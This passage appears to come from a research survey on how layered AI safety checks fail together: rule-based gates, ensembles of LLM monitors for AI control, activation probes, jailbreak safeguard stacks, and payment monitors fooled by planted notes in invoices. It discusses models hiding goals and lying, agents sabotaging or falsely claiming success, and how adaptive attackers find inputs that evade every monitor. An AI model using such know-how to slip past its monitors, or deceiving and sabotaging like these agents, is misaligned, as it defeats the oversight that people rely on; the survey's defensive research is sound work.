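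Nobody adapted the attacks to the checks. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them and word it to influence the judges. The near-zero correlation therefore applies only to these collections, and not to an attacker who looks for actions that both checks miss.

### Checks that follow rules about sequences and permissions

Other fixed checks use information that matching a pattern against a single action can't capture. A *temporal-logic monitor* enforces rules about the order of events, such as allowing an agent to delete a file only after someone has approved it. Most studies of these monitors test them alone or compare them with an LLM judge, but don't count what both miss.

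In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo doesn't record approvals, so the monitor could only flag risky types of action, and a keyword list would have given the same results.

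Account history helped where the records contained it. A rule that flagged bank transfers only to payees absent from earlier account records reduced flags on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rule could distinguish transfers that a gate checking one action at a time could not. But an attacker might influence the records it relied on. Planted text reversed up to 94% of the rule's flags, although a stricter version resisted every text the researchers tried.

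On another benchmark, R-Judge, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs. Most of the harm there was in what the agent wrote, such as private information or bad advice, which does not show up in the sequence of actions. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs to be paired with a check on meaning. That is plausible, but they did not run an LLM, so they could not count how many of the monitor's misses a judge would catch.

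A monitor's miss rate can also depend on which model drives the agent. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) tested one temporal-logic monitor on agents built with eight LLMs. It caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek agent and 6% of those on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. Zhang argues that attacks on some models follow a few common sequences, which a short list of rules can cover, while attacks on others are too varied. The Gemini figures don't fully fit this explanation, because Zhang calculates that eight rules could catch at most 27% of the attacks, yet the seven largest groups of similar attacks make up 40% of those the monitor missed. Whatever the cause of the variation, a joint miss rate measured with one agent model may not hold for another.

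*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing both kinds of check together. It combined LLM-based checks with fixed checks on which agents may communicate, in what format and with what capabilities. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with no protection, 26.4% with the fixed checks, 7.8% with an LLM-based guard on each agent, and 7.7% with both. If the two kinds of check had missed attacks independently, the last figure would be about 7.6%. If the fixed checks had stopped only attacks that the LLM-based guards also stopped, it would be 7.8%. The margin of error is 0.7 points, so the result fits either case. The fixed checks had little chance to help, because many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, and two of the six benchmarks involved only one agent.

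Some systems put an LLM inside the monitor. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), an LLM labels the events in a record, and temporal logic is used to check whether their order breaks a rule. This method was better at finding violations spread over time than LLM judges, which became less accurate as events grew further apart. The two approaches might work well together, but if the labelling model misreads an event, a judge running on the same model could misread it too.

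*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a gate whose rules come with a computer-checked proof, and uses an LLM judge to decide whether an agent broke the benchmark's policy. On a customer-service benchmark, the judge flagged 9.7% of the runs without the gate. This setup can't measure how often the gate and the judge miss the same violation, because a run with a violation they both miss is counted as safe.

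## Groups of LLM monitors

A *monitor* watches an AI system's outputs or actions and flags the suspicious ones. AI control research studies how to oversee a model that may be untrustworthy, for example one that hides a flaw in the code it writes. A monitor as capable as that model might be untrustworthy too, so researchers often use a weaker model that they trust more. People then review only what the monitor ranks as most suspicious. A weaker monitor misses more sabotage, but combining the scores of several weaker monitors might make up for that, provided they don't all miss the same cases.

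### Partial AUC

Monitors usually give each item a suspicion score, so a monitor's miss rate depends on the score at which the defender raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. The *area under the curve* (AUC) averages the share of attacks caught over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant, because nobody can review half of all harmless items. *Partial AUC* (pAUC) averages over the low end only, here up to 10%:

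pAUC = (1 / 0.1) × ∫₀^0.1 C(f) df

C(f) is the share of attacks that the monitor catches at false-alarm rate f. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that ranks items at random flags attacks and harmless items at the same rate, so it scores 0.05.

Researchers often combine monitors by averaging their scores, which is different from blocking an item if either check flags it. In an average, low scores from the other monitors can outweigh one monitor's high score, so a group can do worse than its best member. A group's pAUC also doesn't show how many attacks every member missed.

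### Twelve monitors built on one model

Jha (2026) reports in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that Koran, Yun and colleagues (2026) built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1 mini for *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, varying only the prompts and fine-tuning. Of the diverse groups of five, 94.6% outperformed a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The best diverse group of three gained 2.4 times as much as a group of three monitors of the same kind.

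The 94.6% figure is the share of groups that won, and doesn't measure how much they won by. Two groups of five drawn from the same twelve monitors share about two members on average, so their wins are not independent.

Koran and colleagues also found that choosing monitors purely for their disagreement did worse than choosing at random, because the weakest monitors' disagreements with the others were mostly errors. Grouping helped the weakest base model most, raising pAUC from 0.162 to 0.553. But diverse groups of five did not consistently beat a single, much stronger monitor, GPT-5.1, which scored 0.783.

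### Twenty-four monitors from nine model families

All twelve monitors shared a base model, so they might also have shared its blind spots. Jha tested 24 open-weight models with 0.36 billion to 32 billion parameters, grouped into nine families by who originally trained them. Jha used the same public data as Koran and colleagues, which consisted of 1,375 Python solutions to programming problems, including 172 with a backdoor. The backdoored programs passed the visible tests but failed on a hidden input. Jha removed all code comments because some named the backdoor. Each monitor answered yes or no to whether a program had a backdoor, and its suspicion score was the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers.

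The monitors' pAUC ranged from 0.028, worse than chance, to 0.803. Model size did not reliably predict pAUC, as one model with 32 billion parameters scored only 0.166.

Better monitors agreed more with the other monitors. Jha measured agreement as the correlation between two monitors' scores on the attacks alone. The rank correlation between a monitor's skill and its average agreement with the other 23 was 0.84. Noise could account for part of this, because noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything, but the correlation was still 0.68 among the 18 monitors that did better than chance. Good monitors agree because they find the real backdoors, so low agreement can be a sign of poor monitors that are wrong about different programs.

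### Why agreement does not predict the gain

Koran and colleagues built diverse groups by choosing monitors whose scores had a low average correlation. If this method works, pairs that agree less should gain more from being combined. Across Jha's 276 pairs, the rank correlation between agreement and gain over the better monitor in the pair was only +0.05.

To explain this, Jha splits each monitor's score on an attack into two parts:

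s_m(i) = λ_m d(i) + e_m(i)

Here d(i) is how easy attack i is to detect, λ_m is how closely monitor m follows that, and e_m(i) is the monitor's own error. If all scores and d have a variance of one, and the errors are unrelated to d, the agreement between monitors m and n is:

agreement = λ_m λ_n + Cov(e_m, e_n)

The product λ_m λ_n measures how much both monitors find the same attacks easy or hard, which is shared detection. The covariance measures shared error, which is how much they misjudge the same attacks in ways that general difficulty doesn't explain. Two pairs of monitors that each have an agreement of 0.3 might have very different amounts of shared detection and shared error.

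Jha estimated d from the average score of the other 22 monitors, then calculated how each part correlated with the gain. The first row gives the main test, and the others use attacks that different models wrote:

| Attacks | Shared detection | Shared error | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | −0.25 | +0.26 | +0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.28 | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.28 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
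| GPT-4 | −0.36 | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | +0.01 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
| o1-mini | −0.27 | +0.38 | +0.13 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

In every row but one, the two parts have opposite effects and nearly cancel. The rows are not independent tests, because they all use the same monitors and the last six use the same harmless programs.

The positive sign for shared error is surprising, since monitors that make the same mistakes should gain less from each other. It may reflect skill more than overlap, because shared detection rises with skill and skilled pairs have a stronger best member to outperform. Jha draws no causal conclusion from either sign and claims only that total agreement is uninformative. Even taken separately, shared detection and shared error predict little, and selecting monitors for low shared error did not produce better groups.

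The method also needs some competent monitors in the pool. When Jha estimated d from the weaker half alone, the relationship between skill and shared detection reversed, because agreement among poor monitors is a weak indicator of which attacks are easy. In the studies of judges described earlier, scoring difficulty by other checks' errors had the same weakness.

### Gains shrink as monitors improve

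On average, Jha's groups did worse than their best members, and the gap grew with the group's average skill. For pairs, it rose from 0.013 in the least skilled quarter to 0.175 in the most skilled. For groups of three, it rose from 0.032 to 0.287.

Much of this probably comes from pairing monitors of unequal quality. Jha's figures imply that only four of the 24 monitors scored above 0.2, so at most six of the 276 pairs joined two competent monitors. Most pairs in the top quarter joined a strong monitor with a poor one, and averaging in a poor monitor's scores worsens the result.

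Well-matched pairs also gained little. The best pair in the pool scored 0.808, compared with 0.803 for the best single monitor, and Jha found that pair by searching the test data, which biases the comparison in its favour.

A fairer trial selected groups of monitors on one set of attacks and tested them on another. The best single monitor, also chosen on separate data, scored 0.733. Groups of three chosen only for skill scored 0.723, and groups chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068, which is close to chance.

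### Whether different families help

To test whether monitors from different families complement each other, Jha kept one monitor fixed and compared partners of similar skill from its own family and from others. Partners from other families gave a pAUC 0.008 lower than partners from the same family, a difference within the range expected by chance (p = 0.13). A single attack changes the score by about that much, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

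An earlier version of the study, with 22 monitors, found that models from the same family agreed significantly more than models from different families (a gap of 0.104, p = 0.037). Adding two models reduced the gap to 0.064, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.18). One of the two was a competent model from a family that previously had only poor ones, and it agreed with competent models from other families. The original gap therefore partly reflected which families contained the competent monitors.

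With so few competent monitors, this is weak evidence that model family never matters, but better evidence that a difference in developer is a poor reason to expect monitors to miss different things.

### How far the two studies disagree

The studies addressed different questions, so both results can be true. Their findings also overlap on several points, including that disagreement among weak monitors is mostly error and that grouping helps weak models most.

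| | Koran and colleagues | Jha | Explains the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Backdoored programs and a second benchmark | The same test programs, plus attacks by six models | Probably little |
| Pool | Twelve versions of one model, with pAUC of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 | 24 models, with pAUC of 0.03 to 0.80 | Probably a lot |
| Comparison | A baseline monitor, or a stronger model at similar cost | The group's own best member | A lot |
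| Scoring | Included suspicion ratings from 0 to 10 | Difference between internal yes and no scores | Unclear |

Whether a group of monitors outperforms a single monitor can depend on which single monitor it is compared with. Jha made six versions of one model with different prompts. The best group of these scored 0.226, 52% more than the baseline prompt's 0.149. But the best single prompt scored 0.228, so choosing a better prompt improved the score about as much as building a group. Koran and colleagues also varied fine-tuning, which Jha did not reproduce and which may have made their monitors differ in more useful ways.

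The pools matter because averaging works best when members are about equally good. Scoring might also matter, because whole-number ratings produce many ties and averaging several ratings breaks them. This could improve a group's ranking even if its members all detected the same things. Jha did not measure this effect.

The comparison by Koran and colleagues is useful to a defender choosing between five calls to a small model and one call to a larger model. Jha's is useful to a defender who already has a good monitor and is deciding whether to add another. Neither comparison shows how many attacks would get past a stack that blocks when any monitor flags, because such a stack doesn't average its monitors' scores.

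### Shared errors outside monitoring

Larger studies of LLMs on ordinary questions support Jha's finding that better models agree more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, adapts Cohen's kappa. It compares the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

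Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among 349 models from the public leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 8. Accurate models agreed more often, even after allowing for those factors. On a second leaderboard, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

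These figures don't translate directly into joint misses. They describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but a monitor can miss an attack only by clearing it. For a stack, the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' individual error rates on 1,000 items ranged from 28% to 36%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

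The average phi between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k votes have equal variance and an average correlation of phi, their mean has the same variance as the mean of a smaller number of independent votes, which the formula gives. For k = 9 that number is 2.18, and at this phi it would stay below about 2.6 no matter how many judges were added.

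Pairs of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset. This estimate may understate the role of difficulty, because items that divide people are not necessarily hard for LLMs. Some shared "errors" may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

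Kohli concludes that adding judges is nearly useless, which is right for majority voting but too strong for a system that blocks an item if any judge flags it. If the items had been attacks and the judges' errors had been missed detections, such a system would have missed 5.1% of the attacks, compared with 28% for the best single judge. It would also have blocked every harmless item that any judge wrongly flagged.

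Judges from the same model family sometimes have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On one of their datasets, error correlations were 0.19 higher between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, yet the ten were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges. Yang's judges of agent actions also overlapped heavily across companies.

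### Adding activation probes

LLM monitors from different companies still read the same text, so a forged record could mislead all of them. An *activation probe*, like the two that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, reads the monitored model's internal activity instead of its text. Running a probe takes almost no compute when the defender already has access to that model. Since the activity comes from an LLM, a probe isn't clearly either a model-based or a conventional check.

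*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) gives the clearest example of a lie that a probe can detect and a text monitor can't. The paper tested models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models gave the same denial, but only one was lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%, while a monitor that read only the denials could not have told them apart. The probe can, however, detect a lie only if the model in some sense represents the statement as false. One model promoted a company to paying customers and behaved normally with free users, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials to free users.

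The same team compared probes with LLM monitors on agents carrying out hidden sabotage. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the Kimi K3 monitor. A full AUC can therefore hide differences that matter in use. The probe must have caught, and the monitor missed, at least 25% of the sabotage steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues' main comparison tests the two separately, so it doesn't show how many of the probe's misses the monitor would catch.

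Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did combine probes with LLM classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They used a probe and two fine-tuned LLM classifiers to score about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information from Anthropic's Claude. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, averaging the scores of the probe and the larger LLM classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than averaging the scores of the two LLM classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger LLM classifier's scores than the two LLM classifiers' scores did with each other.

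That is good evidence that a probe makes a better partner than a second, smaller LLM. But Cunningham and colleagues report how closely the monitors' scores correlate, not how often the monitors miss the same cases, and Jha's results show that a monitor with a low correlation isn't always a useful partner. Cunningham and colleagues also used the test data to choose the weights for each average, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. In the version built for production, the probe passes only about 5.5% of conversations to the LLM, so the LLM can't catch anything in the rest.

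Human testers found one serious weakness in that version in about 198,000 attempts. The previous system had no probe, and at its rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for requests about cyberattacks, in which the probe decides clear cases and an LLM decides uncertain ones. The combination had a lower weighted error than the LLM alone, but most of the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The separate miss rates suggest that the two find different attacks hard:

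| Attacks | Probe missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed | Possible joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 0% to 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 0% to 20.7% |

The ranges derived from the totals are too wide to show whether the misses overlap. The weighted error can't narrow them because it combines misses with false alarms and counts some false alarms ten times as heavily as misses.

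### Adding rules and simple text classifiers

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* suggested that adding non-LLM signals might make groups of monitors harder to defeat, but did not test this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares LLM judges with a conventional classifier based on word frequencies at detecting agents that claimed to have finished a task they had failed. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the strongest judge found 13%. Each caught some that the other missed, and their scores correlated at 0.41. Based on the two detection rates alone, both could have missed between 15% and 28% of the false claims, so adding the judge might have raised the classifier's detection rate by anywhere from zero to 13 percentage points.

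*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested a rule-based checker and six LLM judges on 416 copies of correct runs by medical agents, each with a single inserted error, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test. The rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and together they caught 97%. About 3% of the errors therefore got past both, compared with the 3.8% expected if the misses were independent. The difference is about three or four runs, too few to show that the two share fewer misses than independent checks would.

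The judges' performance depended heavily on what they could read. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged more than half of the correct runs. Adding the agent's actions and the medical records system's responses cut false alarms to 7% and made most errors detectable, which more judges reading only the final answer could not have achieved.

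The checker had an advantage in this test because it looked for many of the same kinds of error that Ghafouri inserted. All the correct runs had passed the checker before the experiment began, so the study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add in practice.

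## Measuring joint failure when an attacker adapts

Most of the joint miss rates so far come from fixed collections of attacks. In Yang's test, the misses of the rules and the LLM judges were nearly uncorrelated, yet seven of the 560 harmful actions got past both the rules and Claude Opus. An attacker who knew those seven would use only them and get through every time. Phi measures how strongly misses correlate across a collection, but this attacker needs only one action that both checks miss.

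Attackers who don't know which versions of an attack will get past both checks can search for them. If each check independently misses 1% of versions, one in 10,000 will get past both. An attacker who tries 10,000 versions at random then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer tries. A test set with no joint misses therefore doesn't rule out a successful search.

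Based on its experiments with AI agents, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises that evaluations need to be adaptive, because testers can find new weaknesses in a system that already resists known attacks.

Testing each check separately can also make a stack look weaker than it is, because the attacker needs an item that passes every check and still does harm. A change that gets the item past one check may make another check more likely to catch it.

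### Same goal, same input and whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same goal:** whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goal against each check separately, using a different input for each if necessary.
- **Same input:** whether both checks miss the same input. The formula for the joint miss rate uses this quantity.
- **Whole stack:** whether an attacker who targets the assembled stack achieves the goal.

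Suppose an attacker has ten goals and can write a short or a long input for each. Check A misses every short input and catches every long one, while check B does the reverse.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Same goal | All ten goals succeed against A alone, and all ten against B alone |
| Same input | None of the 20 inputs gets past both checks |
| Whole stack | No goal succeeds with these 20 inputs, but other inputs might work |

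The first result makes the second check look useless, and the second result makes the stack look perfect. If the attacker can write medium-length inputs that both checks miss for four of the ten goals, the stack fails on those four, and neither earlier test would have revealed this.

Yang's test and the npm comparison measured the same-input quantity. Alotaibi and Ahmed found phis of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards against jailbreaks. These measure the same-goal quantity, because the search produced different prompts for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper confused the two quantities.

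### The same prompts through every safeguard

To measure the same-input quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts: 100 from the search against each of the seven safeguards and 100 from the search against Vicuna with no safeguard. They then ran every prompt through every safeguard.

One of the unusual-text filters and one of the probes blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the phi between their failures was 1. Each also had a phi of 1 with the unprotected model, which shows that they failed together because neither blocked anything. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

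On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the unprotected model anyway. The 64% block rate would look like substantial protection to anyone who had not also run the prompts without the probe. These same-input figures come from one run on each model, so their run-to-run variation is unknown.

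### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked whole stacks, which blocked a prompt if any safeguard flagged it. For comparison, they estimated each stack's failure rate as the share of goals on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone. Each figure covers 100 goals and three runs.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured attack success | Success against the best single safeguard |
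|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Vicuna, four different pairs | 59% to 67% | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% |
| Llama 2, all seven safeguards | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Both seven-safeguard stacks let through too few attacks to test the estimate. In each of the other six comparisons, the estimate was 5 to 10 percentage points too low, and every difference was statistically significant.

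The paper attributes these gaps to interactions between safeguards, but random variation between searches could explain much of them. Two searches against unprotected Vicuna both succeed on about 67% of goals, given the phi of 0.62 between them, while a single search succeeds on 74%. Requiring two separate searches to succeed therefore lowers the success rate by 7 points even without a safeguard, compared with gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. The estimate for the six-safeguard stack requires six separate searches to succeed, whereas the attack on the assembled stack needs to succeed only once.

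Testing the safeguards separately overstated the benefit of combining them. Based on those tests, the share of attacks that got through the six-safeguard stack on Vicuna should have been 17 percentage points lower than for its best member alone, but the measured improvement was 7 points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in false alarms, because no attacker is searching for a way past them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that had led to no refusals in the separate tests. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so combining them can produce refusals that neither causes alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the combined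 stack refused 398.

The zero for Llama 2 means the search found no successful attack in 300 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would extend to 1.2%. That limit applies only to this search with this budget.

### A second way of searching

The guard model looked by far the strongest of the seven safeguards until Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second search method:

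| Target | Attack success, first method | Attack success, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Vicuna with the guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second method tested about one-thirtieth as many prompts, which could explain why it did worse against the unprotected model but not why it did better against the guard model. The 95% intervals for the guard model, 1.6% to 5.6% and 15.0% to 23.8%, are far apart.

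In the paper, 81% of the second method's attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model seems to have added little protection against this method. The comparison is rough, because the search for attacks was more extensive against a safeguard than against the unprotected model.

The two methods also mostly succeeded on different attempts. Of the 300 attempts, only three succeeded with both methods, six with only the first, and 55 with only the second. An attacker who could use either method would have got past the guard model on 64 attempts, or 21%, seven times the rate for the first method alone.

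The effectiveness of other safeguards depended even more on the attack. One filter for unusual text blocked all 100 prompts from an older kind of attack and none of the 100 from the main search. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend reporting the attacker and the target model with any measure of overlap. They used two automated attack methods, each separately, so a skilled person who could switch between methods might do better.

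### Payment monitors that read different sources

The jailbreak safeguards all protect one model and mostly examine the same text. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested monitors that check different evidence. An AI agent proposes a payment and attaches a written justification. Each monitor reads the user's request, the proposed payment, the justification and one of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record or the vendor's web portal. Pairing each of four small language models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with each source gives twelve monitors.

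An attacker can try to get a fraudulent payment approved, which is a miss, or a correct one rejected, which is a false alarm. After a pilot study, Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and criteria, then ran a larger test with new payments and attacks, collecting 111,752 verdicts.

Monitors that read the same source tended to approve the same frauds. A forged invoice could fool all four models that read it, while monitors that read the other two sources still caught the fraud. On 99.9% of fraud attempts, all the monitors that were wrong read the same source.

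The design produces part of this pattern, because text planted in one source reaches only the monitors that read it. All twelve monitors read the justification, so the result there is more informative. No text planted in it made any model approve fraud on even half of its attempts, and the highest rate during the attacker's search was 8.3%.

Models that were more susceptible to planted instructions also rejected more correct payments. Zanolini tested 38 notes designed to block correct payments, each written against one or two of the models. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the payments, compared with 17 for Qwen, 9 for Llama and none for Gemma, the smallest model. A note written against one model often worked on another. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, the notes had almost no effect.

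Larger models varied too, although these tests were not planned in advance and mostly reused attacks written for the small models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra followed none of the planted notes, and Gemini 4 Argon followed one. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments targeted by notes in the justification.

Only Opus faced attacks tailored to it. In one run, none of its 640 verdicts was wrong. In another, 11 were wrong, each because Opus took an odd line in the invoice as a sign of tampering and rejected a correct payment. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained that line, even though the line gave no instruction. An attacker may therefore be able to cause false alarms even in a model that resists planted instructions.

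### Sets of monitors that can fail together

Zanolini borrows a method from distributed computing to identify which sets of components can fail together, instead of how many. In the larger test, each attack ran on 40 payments, and the monitors it fooled on at least half of those payments formed a set. Zanolini lists the sets fooled into approving fraud separately from those fooled into rejecting correct payments.

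The two lists determine whether any approval rule can withstand all the attacks. Take three monitors: one LLM reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a *rule engine*, a program that compares the payment's fields with the company's record, checks the third source. A planted note can persuade both LLMs to reject a correct payment, and a forged company record can make the rule engine approve a fraud:

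| Situation | Invoice LLM | Portal LLM | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment with a planted note | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |
| Fraud with a forged company record | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |

The verdicts are identical, so no rule based only on the verdicts can approve the first payment and stop the second. This happens whenever a set from the first list and a set from the second together include every monitor. The two attacks don't have to occur on the same payment, because the rule has to handle either one.

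Replacing the portal LLM with another rule engine solves the problem in this small example. A note can then silence only one monitor, and a forged source can fool only one. A rule that requires two approvals passes the correct payment and blocks the fraud.

### Counting sources instead of votes

With twelve monitors, a forged source can produce four false approvals, so a simple vote must require at least five approvals to be safe. But no threshold can handle both attacks, because the strongest blocking notes stopped eight to ten monitors from approving, leaving only two to four to approve a correct payment.

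Zanolini's alternative is to approve a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. The table compares this with several ways of counting votes. Zanolini chose the settings of the counting rules on half of the attacks and tested every rule on the other half:

| Rule for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
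| Weighted vote, the best counting rule | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The last row shows the familiar rule that any flag blocks the item. This rule rejects almost every correct payment because an attacker has to get only one of the twelve monitors to flag it. Most of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so a company would see different false-alarm rates in ordinary use.

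The two-source rule rejected 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the weighted vote (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini also chose the settings without the attacks written against one model, then tested on those attacks. In four such tests, the advantage was 3.6 to 5.3 points. It was statistically significant in all four but below the planned minimum of 5 points in three.

The rule's remaining weakness is that fraud goes through if a forged source fools the monitors that read it and one other monitor approves by mistake. A stricter rule that withstands one such mistake let through no fraud, but it rejected 13.2% of correct payments.

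### The failed worst-case test

The larger test also showed that no rule could withstand every measured attack on the twelve LLM monitors. One blocking note fooled ten monitors, and the other two both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make those two approve a fraud, so the situation was the same as in the three-monitor example.

Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so. Six notes written against pairs of models to cause this failure had not succeeded, but a note aimed only at Gemma did.

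The worst-case test counts a monitor as always fooled by an attack that fools it only half the time. Seven of the ten monitors rejected only 50% to 65% of the payments carrying this note. On many payments, at least one monitor with another source probably still approved. That may be why the two-source rule did much better in practice than the worst-case result suggests. When an attacker could choose the most damaging of the 84 attack conditions against each rule, the two-source rule rejected 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote 60% and a simple majority all of them.

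Zanolini had also planned a test with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compared the payment with the company's vendor record. The note that had got past ten monitors had no effect on the engine, so approvals were now based on two sources, the invoice and the company's record. With the engine included, a rule could withstand every measured attack. The two-source rule rejected 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

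The results cover only the attacks that were measured. When Zanolini replayed 18 notes from the pilot, one fooled a set of monitors that none of the new attacks had fooled together. The two-source rule could still handle that set, but the replay shows that a list of such sets built from known attacks can be incomplete. Another attacker rewrote the justification to try to change the rule's own decision, but it changed none of the final test decisions. That attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters that could edit only one text field, so its failure is weak evidence about stronger attackers.

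### Checks that cannot be persuaded

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) and ESET's *GuardBreaker* describe real malware that carried text aimed at AI analysts. Such text can't change a fixed rule's criteria, but an attacker who knows the rule may still be able to evade it. How much this knowledge helps depends on whether the attacker controls what the rule examines.

Zanolini's rule engine compares a payment with a record that the attacker doesn't normally control, so an attacker who knows the rule still has to forge the record. But one engine can't protect correct payments from every attack. If an attacker gets all twelve LLMs to reject a correct payment, only the engine approves it, and the two-source rule blocks it. Zanolini calculates that three rule engines on three independent records would be needed to withstand such an attack together with one forged record.

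Zanolini concedes that the payment test wouldn't need LLMs if it used three such engines. But only the company's record in that test is a structured table. The invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so something has to read them. A rule engine that compares fields also can't judge a contract clause or notice that a payment matching every record might be a duplicate.

Pattern-matching rules, such as those in Yang's gate, are easier to avoid because the attacker writes the text they examine. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) studied 292 rules for SIEM systems, which collect event logs from across a company's network and search them for signs of attack. Attackers could fully evade 110 of the rules and partly evade another 19. The paper proposes adding a check that compares each event with both the rules and known harmless activity to detect evasion attempts.

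A rule that attackers can avoid may still stop those who haven't adapted to it. On Llama 2, the simpler of the two unusual-text filters that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked 295 of the 800 shared prompts, including some that would otherwise have succeeded. But it blocked none of the 100 prompts from the search designed to evade it. Testing with only the shared prompts would therefore overstate the filter's value as a second layer against an attacker who knows about it.

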